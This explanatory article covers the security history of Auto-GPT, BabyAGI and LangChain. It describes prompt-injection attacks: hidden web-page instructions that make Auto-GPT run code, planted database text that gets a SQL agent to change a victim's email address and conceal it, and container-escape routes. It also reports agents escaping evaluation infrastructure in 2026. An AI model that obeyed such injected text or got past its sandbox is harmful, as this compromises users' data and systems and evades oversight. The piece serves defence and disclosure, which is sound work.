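# The security record of the 2023 autonomous agent boom and what it revealed

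## The agent projects of 2023 and how flaws in them are reported

An autonomous agent, in the sense the term took on in 2023, is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action and other software carries it out. The model only produces text, some of which the software turns into web searches, saved files and running code. In spring 2023 two small open-source agents, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, gained very large followings within weeks of their release. Security researchers soon reported serious flaws in Auto-GPT and in several frameworks, the libraries and toolkits developers use to build agents and other language-model applications.

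Auto-GPT came from Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that tries to apply video game techniques in other fields. According to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), Richards uploaded it to GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, on 30 March 2023. GitHub users can star a project, which works roughly like bookmarking it. On 2 April, Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) listed 2,104 stars for Auto-GPT, 1,509 of them from that day. By 15 April, Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) counted 67,717, well ahead of the source code of Twitter's recommendation algorithm. Developers had also made 9,729 forks, which are copies of the code that they could change.

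The project's star count passed 138,000 before the end of June and has grown slowly since. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* showed about 188,200 stars in late November 2026 for AutoGPT, as the developers now spell the name, so the project gained nearly three quarters of its stars in its first three months. Stars measure curiosity, but they don't show how many people ran the program, let alone how many ran it on a computer that held anything worth stealing.

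BabyAGI began as a prototype that Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, posted on Twitter. He wanted to see whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could run a company by itself. The version he shared on GitHub had 140 lines, 105 of them code. In an accompanying note, he said that he was new to open source and would mostly look at bug reports and proposed changes at night, once his children were in bed. Kahn reports that this first BabyAGI did not act on the model's output, which matters for security, but other developers, including a team from the framework LangChain, soon built versions that did.

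Both developers were open about their projects' limits. The README for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described it as "just an experiment" and required users to accept all risks, including data loss and system failure. Nakajima later labelled his project "Not meant for production use", in a notice that Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* reproduces. In mid-April, Kahn listed the dangers as surprise bills from OpenAI, fraud, misinformation and unintended purchases. None of these involved an outsider taking over someone else's agent, although researchers had already described how that could happen.

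### What happens when an agent runs

Auto-GPT runs in a simple loop. If a user asks for a report comparing headphones, the program first wraps the request in a long set of standing instructions, which Weng (2023) reproduced in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. These give the agent a name and a role, list up to five goals, and tell the model to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance". They also list twenty commands with their required arguments and prescribe the exact format of every reply.

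The model has to answer in JSON, a structured data format that other software can parse. One part of the reply holds the model's "thoughts", which include some reasoning, a plan and a little self-criticism. The other part names a single command. In the headphones example, the first reply might name the browsing command and give a web address and a question about the page. The software reads the command name and finds the matching function.

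*Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (Positive Security, 2023) explains that a setting determines what happens after the model names a command. By default, Auto-GPT shows the user the planned action and asks them to allow or refuse it. In continuous mode, it runs the command immediately. Auto-GPT then adds the result to a transcript that already holds the user's input and the model's earlier thoughts, and sends all of it back to the model, which names the next command. The cycle repeats until the model picks the command that marks the task as finished or the user stops the program.

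Weng noted that much of Auto-GPT's code only parsed the model's replies, which were not always in the right format. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a somewhat different loop, in which the model creates tasks, carries them out and orders the remaining ones, drawing on earlier results stored in a database.

Most of Auto-GPT's twenty commands, such as the ones that generated an image or did nothing, could do little harm. Browsing and searching matter for security because they bring in text that strangers wrote, and writing and deleting files matter because they leave lasting changes on the computer. Running Python code matters most, since an unconfined Python program can do nearly anything its user can do. By version 0.4.2, Auto-GPT had a command that created a Python program and ran it in one step. An agent misled by a malicious web page may act on it, whereas a chatbot would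 only give a bad answer.

### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, before Auto-GPT or BabyAGI existed. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. A revised version mentions Auto-GPT and calls for research on security as systems move towards "more autonomy and less human oversight".

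Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address, and a careless program passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never treat a name as a command. Language models don't allow this separation, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may well follow it, because the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence reach the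 model in the same form. Auto-GPT's transcript has the same weakness, because it combines the user's goals, the model's plan and material from a stranger's web page in one stream of text.

Developers do label the parts of that stream. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a reason for this. They trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes a passage to. Text that sounded like a user's request registered as the user's, even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

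*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and have no enforced separation between the two. The proof doesn't rule out perfect prevention in models built differently. David C is more pessimistic and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

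Training has still helped. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures, which put the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. At that rate, about one indirect attempt in 35 still succeeds. Such test scores probably overstate the models' robustness. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers who could adapt succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark results.

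*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences inside the model. It therefore proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and putting the protection in the software around it.

### Containers and sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to stop code from accessing the rest of the computer. Android phones, for example, use sandboxes to keep apps out of each other's files. Sandboxing follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires.

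The sandbox for an agent is often a container, which packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and gives it a private view of the machine, with its own file system and list of running programs. Docker is the common tool for making and running containers. A container normally shares the core of the operating system with the host, the machine it runs on. Whoever starts the container can also give it access to folders on the host, with or without permission to change their contents. Some access of this kind is hard to avoid because an agent needs somewhere to save its work, but it is an obvious place for mistakes.

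A sandbox escape is a flaw that lets code inside a sandbox affect the system outside it. When people ran Auto-GPT directly on their own computers, it executed the model's Python code in a temporary Docker container that should have had no access to files outside one workspace folder. GCVE's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) records that this isolation was inadequate in versions before 0.4.3. Well-funded companies also have trouble with isolation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped through infrastructure they shared with other systems, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

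A container limits what an agent can reach, but even a flawless one does not control how the agent uses the access its user has given it. An agent that can read a mailbox and has an unrestricted internet connection can send the mail to a stranger without escaping the container.

### From private report to public record

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maintainers, because publishing it immediately would alert attackers at the same time as users. The details come out once the maintainers have had time to prepare a fix. The maintainers then publish an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability, the versions affected and the fix.

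Most serious flaws also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered public record of one vulnerability. The number lets researchers, maintainers and company security teams confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. For one of the Auto-GPT flaws, OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links the number to the project's GitHub advisory, gives the publication date as 13 July 2023 and identifies version 0.4.3 as the release with the fix. OSV lists GitHub, one of many organisations that can issue CVE numbers, as the assigner. A number may exist for some time before outsiders can look up what it stands for. The GCVE entry on the workspace flaw, for example, shows that its number was reserved on 29 June and published on 13 July.

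The record usually includes a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Analysts answer a fixed set of questions about whether the attacker already needs access to the machine, how difficult the attack is, whether the user has to do something for it to work, and how badly it would damage the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a number. The number looks more objective than it is, because analysts can answer the same question differently. OSV gives CVE-2023-37273 a score of 8.1, based on the assumption that the user has to take some action. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it 8.8, the figure in Intruder's *CVE-2023-37273*, based on the assumption that no user action is needed. The basic score does not account for how many people run the software or whether anyone has attacked it.

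Some companies and platforms also offer a bug bounty, a payment for a valid report. The payment gives researchers a reason to examine software they would otherwise ignore, and to report the flaws they find instead of selling them.

This procedure depends on a maintainer who reads the reports, users who install the updates, and the existence of a fix. The first two were a lot to expect of a project that was a few weeks old and whose author read his messages in the evening. As for the third, maintainers can correct a badly configured container in the next release, but they cannot release a version in which the model reliably tells instructions from data. CVEs therefore tend to cover one way of attacking one product, rather than the underlying weakness in language models, which does not suit a record with a "fixed in" field. Cross notes, for example, that EchoLeak has its own number, CVE-2025-32711.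 This flaw let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by indirect injection, without any action by the user.

### A grade for the whole field

On 28 June 2023, in the middle of the boom, the company Rezilion (2023) announced a study of the 50 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub. On average, the projects had 15,909 stars and were 3.77 months old. Their mean score was 4.60 on the OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that grades projects from 0 to 10. Auto-GPT, the most popular of them with over 138,000 stars, scored 3.7.

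SiliconANGLE's *Security threats of AI large language models are mounting* (2023) reports that no project scored above 6.1 and that the more popular projects tended to score lower, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers found automated workflows that fetched untrusted code or wrote secret credentials into logs. In one of the AutoGPT projects, a single developer had published major portions of the code without anyone else validating them.

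A Scorecard result mostly reflects how well a project is maintained. The tool checks how active the developers are, what other software the project depends on and whether it contains binary files, which are hard for reviewers to read. It also covers known vulnerabilities, according to a summary on CISO2CISO, but it does not look for new ones as a researcher would. The score of 3.7 therefore could not have shown whether Auto-GPT's container had a security flaw.

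*Unveiling the Risks* also covers only projects that had at least 3,000 stars and were created within roughly the previous eight months. This rule partly accounts for their low average age, which affects the scores, since many of the poorer ones went to projects that were simply new and not very well maintained. Rezilion had a commercial interest as well, because its security software included the same Scorecard results, as it mentioned in the announcement. Trade outlets such as Help Net Security, in *Popular generative AI projects pose serious security threat*, repeated the figures almost word for word, so the wide coverage adds no independent support.

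The evidence supports a narrower claim than Rezilion's warning of "high security risk", but it is still uncomfortable. More than a hundred thousand people had starred Auto-GPT, a program that could run code on their computers, and its development practices scored below the average for a very young field. Positive Security published its own findings on Auto-GPT the day after Rezilion's warning.

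## LangChain: model-written code run without a sandbox

The first serious disclosure of 2023 came two months before Auto-GPT's release and concerned LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to databases, websites and other software. LangChain offers agents, but most of its early flaws were in simpler components called chains. A chain follows a fixed series of steps. It places the user's question in a prompt template, sends the prompt to the model, turns the reply into a call to an outside service and formats the result.

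NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains why this design is risky. Anyone who can influence the model's reply, for instance by prompt injection, can also influence the call to the outside service. The damage depends on what that service can do, which in LangChain's math chain was almost anything.

### The math chain

Language models in early 2023 often got arithmetic wrong, so LangChain's LLMMathChain had the model write a short Python program to do the calculation. The chain ran the program with Python's exec function, which runs any code it receives, without a sandbox or a check that the code was mathematical. The program therefore had the same access to the server as the application itself.

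The developers had apparently relied on the prompt template to restrict the model to mathematics. But the user's question was part of the same prompt, and a user who gave an order instead of asking a question could get the model to pass on code of the user's choosing. This allowed remote code execution, in which an outsider runs their own code on someone else's computer. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, used it to read a file on the machine that ran the chain just by submitting a question.

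Someone outside NVIDIA first reported the flaw publicly on 30 January 2023, in an issue on LangChain's GitHub page, where attackers could read it too. Two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. While the developers were still discussing a fix, the blog post *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* warned programmers to keep users' input away from any chain that ran Python code or database queries, unless they knew what they were doing.

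NVIDIA had found the flaw independently. It requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet mitigated it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on 5 April, nine weeks after the first report.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. An attacker could exploit it over a network, without an account or any action by another user, and take complete control. This worst case assumes an application that offers the math chain to strangers. A developer who typed their own questions into it at home was in little danger, and NVIDIA noted that the problem only affected services using this particular chain. In an assessment added to the record in February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as total and the attack as possible to automate, but listed no exploitation.

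The repair took several attempts. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes an early proposal to replace exec with eval, a related Python function. This blocked some of the attacks in the original report, but an attacker could still run system commands. Other developers noticed, and the discussion turned to ways to confine the code, such as a restricted version of Python or a small container. According to a later GitHub issue, problems with the software environment hindered sandboxing. LangChain settled on numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions.

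This was a better idea than filtering Python code, because a calculator doesn't need a full programming language. But OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023), dated 1 September, records that an attacker could run arbitrary code through numexpr's evaluation function. LangChain made a second repair in version 0.0.308. According to the GitHub issue, LangChain still used exec in two other tools after the first repair.

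The sources differ on which versions had the original flaw. MITRE describes it as present "through 0.0.131", while NVIDIA says it was fixed in 0.0.141. Most likely, 0.0.131 was the latest version anyone had checked when MITRE wrote the record. MITRE has not revised its description since 5 April 2023, and the record links to an earlier proposed change instead of the one that introduced numexpr. If this explanation is right, the versions in between were also vulnerable, and a security scanner that relied on the record's version range would have passed them as safe.

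### Request forgery and SQL injection

NVIDIA reported two more flaws to LangChain on 20 April 2023. One was in APIChain, which has the model read a web service's documentation and write a request to it. An attacker could make the chain send its request to a different address. This attack, called server-side request forgery, is dangerous because a company's server can often reach internal systems that an outsider cannot. The other flaw was SQL injection in SQLDatabaseChain, which turns a user's question into a database query and runs it.

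Separating commands from data, the usual remedy for SQL injection, helps little with SQLDatabaseChain, because the chain's purpose is to have the model write the command. Unless someone has restricted the chain's permissions, the database will run queries that the user has no right to make.

Both flaws still worked in version 0.0.193, according to NVIDIA, which published all three findings in early August with LangChain's approval. It went public partly because, it said, LangChain had removed the affected components from its latest version. That was probably true of SQLDatabaseChain. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) lists 0.0.247 as the version that fixed the SQL flaw, and LangChain had announced that the component would leave the core package at the end of July. The flaw had therefore been open for about three months.

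APIChain was not moved. GitHub's advisory for this flaw (CVE-2023-32786), *GHSA-6h8p-4hx9-w66c* (2023), links to version 0.0.329 for the fix. According to Miggo's *CVE-2023-32786*, the fix checks each request against a list of allowed domains. Version 0.0.329 must have come out in mid-October or later, because the earlier version 0.0.317 already contained the fix for a flaw discovered on 13 October. So APIChain remained vulnerable for about six months after NVIDIA's report, including more than two months in which NVIDIA's readers had reason to think it was gone.

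The flaw from 13 October, CVE-2023-46229, also allowed request forgery. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that LangChain's tool for loading all the pages in a website's sitemap would visit any address listed there. A malicious sitemap could therefore direct it to addresses inside a company's internal network. LangChain added a setting for allowed domains, and OSV's *CVE-2023-46229* (2023) listed the fix within a week of the discovery. OSV names a different loader, one that follows links from page to page, but both accounts cite the same code change.

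The SQL flaw received two CVE numbers. NVIDIA used CVE-2023-32785, which was withdrawn as a duplicate, according to the notice quoted in exploitDog's *GHSA-8h5w-f6q9-wg35* (2023). MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), published on 6 July, covers the same flaw. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 7.5, assuming an attacker can read data but not change it, whereas the advisory on exploitDog rates it at 9.8.

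### Testing a database chatbot

An experiment from the same period supports the higher score. For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) built a small job-advert website with a chatbot that answered questions from the site's database. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain 0.0.189, which still had the SQL flaw. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

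The team tested two versions of the chatbot, one using SQLDatabaseChain, which runs a single query for each question, and one using LangChain's SQL agent, which can run as many queries as the model generates. They ran each of seven representative attacks 30 times. They then added a chatbot to an existing online bookshop with over 200,000 books and two million reviews, and tried the same attacks with and without four defences.

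| Attack | Success against the chain | Success against the agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read out a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
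| Falsify an answer to another user through text planted in the database | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Change another user's email address through planted text | Not possible | 100% | Restricted permissions, second model |

The first three attacks took no skill, since LangChain's default prompt placed no limits on what users could ask for. Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. A rule against changing data stopped a crude attempt to override it, but a more elaborate attempt succeeded every time. A rule that users could see only their own records blocked a direct request for someone else's email address, but failed when the user falsely claimed to be that person. The team knew of no way to write a prompt that would provably withstand every input.

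In the last two attacks, the attacker placed text in a job advert instead of messaging the chatbot, and the attack started when another user asked about the available jobs. The most serious one replaced a victim's email address, which would let the attacker take over the account, and then had the chatbot answer the original question so that nothing looked wrong. It took several queries, so it could work only against the agent, where the model decided how many steps to take, and not against the chain, which followed a fixed sequence.

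Pedro and colleagues tested six other models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, with the attacks that had got past rules in the prompt or used planted text. Two small open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the agent. GPT-4 resisted best. It needed more complicated attacks, and the takeover of the email address failed against it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the address, but they revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck repeating the change. The researchers attributed this to trouble following complex instructions, not to an ability to detect the attack. All of these models are long out of date, so the success rates are a poor guide to current ones.

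The defences have aged better, because two of the four do not depend on the model's judgement. Restricted permissions give the chatbot a database account that can read but not write. Query rewriting uses ordinary code to narrow each query to the records the current user may see. Preloading puts the user's own data in the prompt at the start, so the chatbot has less reason to query the database for it. The fourth defence passes the results of each query to a second model, which looks for planted instructions. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can mislead that model too. This check added an average of 0.4 seconds to each answer, while query rewriting took less than two milliseconds.

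Together, the four defences stopped all seven original attacks, but the researchers did not try to design new ones to get around the defences. The result for permissions is the most convincing, since a database account without write access cannot delete a table, whatever the prompt.

### Moving the flaws to a separate package

LangChain instead chose to move all code with CVEs into a new package, langchain_experimental, with "Zero changes to functionality" (LangChain, 2023). Its creator, Harrison Chase, submitted the plan as change 8092 on 21 July 2023, under the title "remove CVEs". The change listed SQLDatabaseChain, PALChain (a relative of the math chain), and the part of the load_prompt function that handled Python files. The old copies stayed in the core package for another week to give developers time to adapt.

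In a GitHub discussion of the plan, LangChain said that the core package would become smaller and lose its CVEs, and that contributors could try out ideas elsewhere without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code. The developers expected the change to cause some short-term trouble but thought a core package with "no security vulnerabilities" was worth it.

Most of the seven comments below the announcement were about practical problems, and nobody asked whether anyone would repair the components. One developer's installation tool had stopped working. Another asked how much the change would affect their application, which used database agents, and whether the disruption would be temporary. A third was building an SQL agent and could not load SQLDatabaseChain from either the old package or the new one. Others asked whether LangChain's TypeScript version would change in the same way and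 where an unfinished contribution now belonged.

On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced in *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental* that it had moved all components that had raised CVEs out of the core package. LLMMathChain stayed because LangChain had replaced its use of exec. APIChain also stayed, and its flaw had a reserved CVE number but no public advisory until October. The claim that the core package would have no vulnerabilities was therefore wrong from the start.

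The move still has a good case behind it. Some of these components can't be made safe without losing their purpose, because a tool that runs whatever Python code a model writes will also run harmful code. The developer who deploys the tool has to protect against this with a sandbox and tight permissions. Putting the tool in a package labelled experimental at least makes that developer choose the risk deliberately. The benefit to other users was more concrete. A company that used LangChain only to search its own documents no longer had to install code that could run arbitrary database queries, and its scanner stopped flagging components the company never used.

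The code was just as dangerous as before for people who did use those components. They changed the line that loaded SQLDatabaseChain, and the chain still ran whatever query the model produced. Developers who followed LangChain's instructions would probably also have stopped seeing alerts about the flaw. Scanners generally look up flaws by package name and version, and GitLab's record of the SQL flaw covers only the core package before 0.0.247. In June 2026, ecosyste.ms listed five advisories for langchain-experimental, and none of their titles mentioned SQL injection.

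Change 8092 was thus a reasonable way to label dangerous code, but a poor basis for listing the flaw as fixed. A careful reader of the announcement would have understood the difference, but an automated scanner could check only the version number.

### PALChain after the move

PALChain is named after program-aided language models, a technique in which a model solves a problem by writing a program. Like the original math chain, PALChain ran that program directly. Several vulnerability records from 2023 cover it, including OSV's *PYSEC-2023-146* (2023), which lists a severity score of 9.8. Attackers could bypass LangChain's fix for one of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2023-36258.

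PALChain checked the model's code before running it. According to Unit 42, developers could forbid the code to import other Python modules, and the check had a denylist of four dangerous functions. But Python usually offers several ways to do the same thing, and Unit 42 found an import method that the check did not cover, which it reported on 1 September 2023. The flaw became CVE-2023-44467, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) also scores it at 9.8.

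One day after the report, LangChain put a warning on the package's download page, and it later extended the denylist. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026), attackers could still get around the longer list through eight Python features it left out. Version 0.0.52 of langchain_experimental fixed this third flaw, CVE-2024-27444. Developers who rely on a denylist must think of every dangerous route, and Python has too many for that. They would not need to predict the attack if they ran the code in a sound sandbox.

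The move made it harder to tell from the vulnerability records which copies were safe, though it did not cause these bypasses, which could just as well have happened in the core package. The two packages number their versions separately. GitLab describes CVE-2023-44467 as a flaw in LangChain before 0.0.306, a version number of the core package, which should no longer have contained PALChain. It then lists langchain_experimental up to version 0.0.14 as affected, and still reported in May 2026 that no solution was available. Unit 42 applies the number 0.0.306 to langchain_experimental, which had only reached 0.0.52 the following year.

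The new package also introduced new flaws. LangChain had said it hoped to accept experimental features faster after the split, and on 5 October 2023 it added another math component, LLMSymbolicMathChain. This component passed the model's output to a function in the SymPy mathematics library that uses eval, the same Python function used in the inadequate early proposal for the original math chain. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026) records the resulting code-execution flaw as CVE-2024-46946.

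Researchers had little incentive to look for such mistakes. For some time LangChain ran a bug bounty through the platform huntr, but it excluded langchain_experimental, the code most likely to contain a serious flaw. Under the rules, reports about the package would be "marked as interesting or waste of time" and published without payment. The exclusion was still in a copy of the security policy from autumn 2025.

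The split did not keep this kind of flaw out of the main package either. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) describes a component that translated questions into queries for a graph database, which stores data as a network of linked items. Prompt injection let attackers read, change or delete that data, as Pedro and colleagues had done through SQLDatabaseChain. LLMSmith, an academic scanning tool, found other flaws in LangChain.

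By 2026 langchain_experimental was widely downloaded, although its developers did not recommend it for production. Ecosyste.ms counted about 2.5 million downloads in a month and 51 other packages that depended on it. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so it certainly had far fewer users. LangChain now announces on the download page that the package is "being sunset", next to the old warning to run parts of it only in a sandbox. LangChain has archived the repository, which was last changed on 22 May 2026, but existing copies will keep working with any flaws they have.

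### LangChain's current policy and recent advisories

LangChain's *Security policy* now explains more clearly what the company expects of developers. It advises them to give a model only the permissions it needs, and to assume that the model may use those permissions in any way they allow. If a database account can delete data, developers should expect that the model may delete some. The policy also recommends combining several protections, such as read-only access and a container. This advice fits the results of Pedro and colleagues, who stopped four of the seven attacks by restricting permissions.

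LangChain takes reports of flaws in its open-source projects through the disclosure platform Intigriti. The programme's rules count prompt injection as a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. They treat running code or configuration supplied by a developer as expected behaviour.

The original math chain would probably still qualify under these rules, because LangChain's own code passed the model's reply to exec. SQLDatabaseChain is a harder case, because its purpose was to run model-written queries and the developer decided what its database account could do. Under the new policy, LangChain could reasonably reject a report like NVIDIA's as a matter for the developer, but a developer who never reads the policy would remain exposed.

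The programme also excludes deprecated features and archived repositories, which rules out langchain_experimental. According to its statistics, it has received 190 reports, accepted 25 and paid out $13,250 in total, although its terms offer no bounties. The low acceptance rate may partly reflect poor submissions, since the rules exclude reports that come mostly from AI or other automated tools without a human check.

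Many of the advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe familiar programming errors. LangChain can save its objects as structured text and restore them later, and it marks them with a reserved key. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* records that two saving functions did not neutralise this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so LangChain could restore text from a user as one of its own trusted objects. Prompt injection also gives data more power than it should have, but here the developers could fix the problem completely by handling the key correctly, which they did in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

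GitHub's *GHSA-PJWX-R37V-7724* (2026), from May, describes a related weakness in older code that would restore any trusted LangChain object when it needed only a few kinds (CVE-2026-44843). Another advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026), warns that applications accepting whole prompt templates from outsiders could expose Python's internal data.

Tokarev, a researcher at the data security company Cyera, argues that such errors deserve more attention than exotic attacks on models. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) reports three flaws in LangChain and its sister framework LangGraph, and calls the ordinary software that connects a model to the rest of the business the biggest threat to companies' AI data. Cyera has an interest in this conclusion because it sells protection for that data, but LangChain's recent advisories are consistent with it.

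Some of these components had had vulnerabilities before. The function load_prompt, part of which LangChain had moved out in 2023, also let attackers supply file paths that led outside the intended folder. DepScope's *langchain-core*, which lists Tokarev among those who reported the flaw, gives version 1.2.22 as the fix and notes that the old functions are now deprecated. Request forgery also reappeared in the JavaScript edition of the web crawler that OSV had named in 2023. OSV's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), published on 11 February, describes a faulty check on which addresses the crawler could visit. OSV's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026), published two weeks later, describes another bypass, in which a permitted page redirects the crawler to a forbidden one. Both flaws have a modest severity score of 4.1.

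The advisory most relevant to agents, dated 12 June 2026, covers a tool that lets an agent search for files inside a chosen folder. According to LangChain's advisory on GitHub (2026), the tool checked the starting folder but not the search pattern or the real location of the files it found, so a search could reach files outside the folder. The copy at GitLab mentions a model acting on untrusted input as one way this could happen. LangChain had no evidence that anyone had triggered the flaw in practice, and it released a fix in version 1.3.9. The disclosure programme still accepts reports of this kind of prompt injection because the framework was supposed to keep searches inside the folder and did not.

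LangChain has also begun to write such boundaries down. In April 2026 Kennedy (2026) proposed adding threat models for the two main packages, setting out which inputs the software trusts and which attacks it should withstand. The threat model for langchain-core covers eleven components and identifies six threats. For LangSmith, the company's platform for debugging and monitoring agents, OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) recommends that organisations treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them as carefully as program code.

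Radical Notion's *langchain Vulnerabilities* listed 27 CVEs for LangChain in June 2026. Public attack examples existed for 21 of them, but none appeared in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That absence is only partly reassuring, because LangChain runs inside other companies' applications, and the victim of an attack on one may never learn which library let the attacker in.

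## Auto-GPT: code that could escape its sandbox

An attacker could exploit LangChain's math chain only through an application that let strangers use it. Auto-GPT ran on its user's own computer and took requests only from that user, but it also read web pages. In June 2023, the security company Positive Security examined what a malicious page could make it do. Within a week, the researchers had built a page that led Auto-GPT to run their code and found a way for that code to escape its container and take control of the computer.

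### From a web page to running code

In the demonstration, a user gives Auto-GPT a harmless task, such as summarising a website. The site looks ordinary to human visitors but contains hidden instructions for the model to run a program. Auto-GPT adds the result of its visit to the transcript, and the model may then follow those instructions when it chooses the next command. The attacker doesn't need a bug to run code this way, because Auto-GPT's normal commands included writing and running Python programs.

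Browsing was the most direct way for an attacker to get text into Auto-GPT's transcript, but search results also brought in strangers' text, and with a plugin Auto-GPT could read incoming email. The researchers checked whether an attacker could buy a place in the search results. Auto-GPT used DuckDuckGo by default and received no sponsored results in their tests.

Positive Security found it "trivially easy" to get the model to attempt the page's instructions, but harder to get it to follow specific ones without mistakes. After about a day of work on the wording, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. This figure is only a rough measure because the researchers did not report how many attempts they made. Even a much lower rate could be enough for an attacker with a popular web page.

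Most of the difficulty arose because Auto-GPT had a model summarise each web page and put the summary in the transcript instead of the full text. A summary keeps the gist of a page but loses the exact wording, which a computer program needs in order to work. The researchers found two ways to get their text through intact. One was a second prompt injection, aimed at the model that wrote the summary.

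GPT-4's habits also caused some trouble. When the page gave a reason for running the program, the model often ignored the program and wrote its own for what it took to be the same purpose, so plain orders worked better. It also sometimes rewrote code meant to download and run a second program so that the code only displayed the download. When the researchers wrote that step differently, the model never changed the new version. They concluded that GPT-4 had learned from its training data to avoid one notorious Python function, without any deeper understanding of the danger. That is plausible, although they compared only a few versions of the code.

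The intended safeguard was the user, not any of these obstacles. Auto-GPT needed the user's approval for each command unless it was in continuous mode or the user had approved several steps in advance. If the command went ahead, the damage depended on where the code ran.

### Why the host version isolated code better

Users could run Auto-GPT inside a Docker container or directly on their own computer. In the Docker version, Auto-GPT and the Python code it generated ran in the same container, so malicious code could reach everything Auto-GPT could reach there, including the user's OpenAI key. Anyone with that key can run up charges on the user's account.

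When Auto-GPT ran on the host, it had the user's ordinary permissions, but the Python code it generated ran in a clean, temporary container that held only the workspace folder, so that code could not access the OpenAI key. Positive Security called this "ironic", since one would expect the Docker version to provide better isolation.

The developers had chosen this arrangement deliberately. On 6 May 2023, Jwdev-wr (2023) proposed in *fix/execute_code* that the host version run Python files directly on the computer. Another contributor, Boostrix, objected that Auto-GPT was already "just a fancy RCE-engine" (RCE stands for remote code execution) and suggested at least giving it a separate user account. A third, k-boikov, closed the proposal four days later, explaining that Docker users were already in a sandbox and could run Python safely, while for everyone else the program supplied its own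 sandbox.

That was a good reason to reject the proposal, but k-boikov assumed that any container would be enough. A container protects what is outside it, and the Docker version kept the key inside. The container also had to be properly isolated, which k-boikov took for granted.

Jwdev-wr had a valid complaint, because the clean container lacked common Python libraries such as numpy, and an agent that needed one could get stuck in a loop trying to run its program. Users noticed every day that Auto-GPT worked less well in the container, but the benefit of isolation would show only during an attack.

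### A start-up file that the container could change

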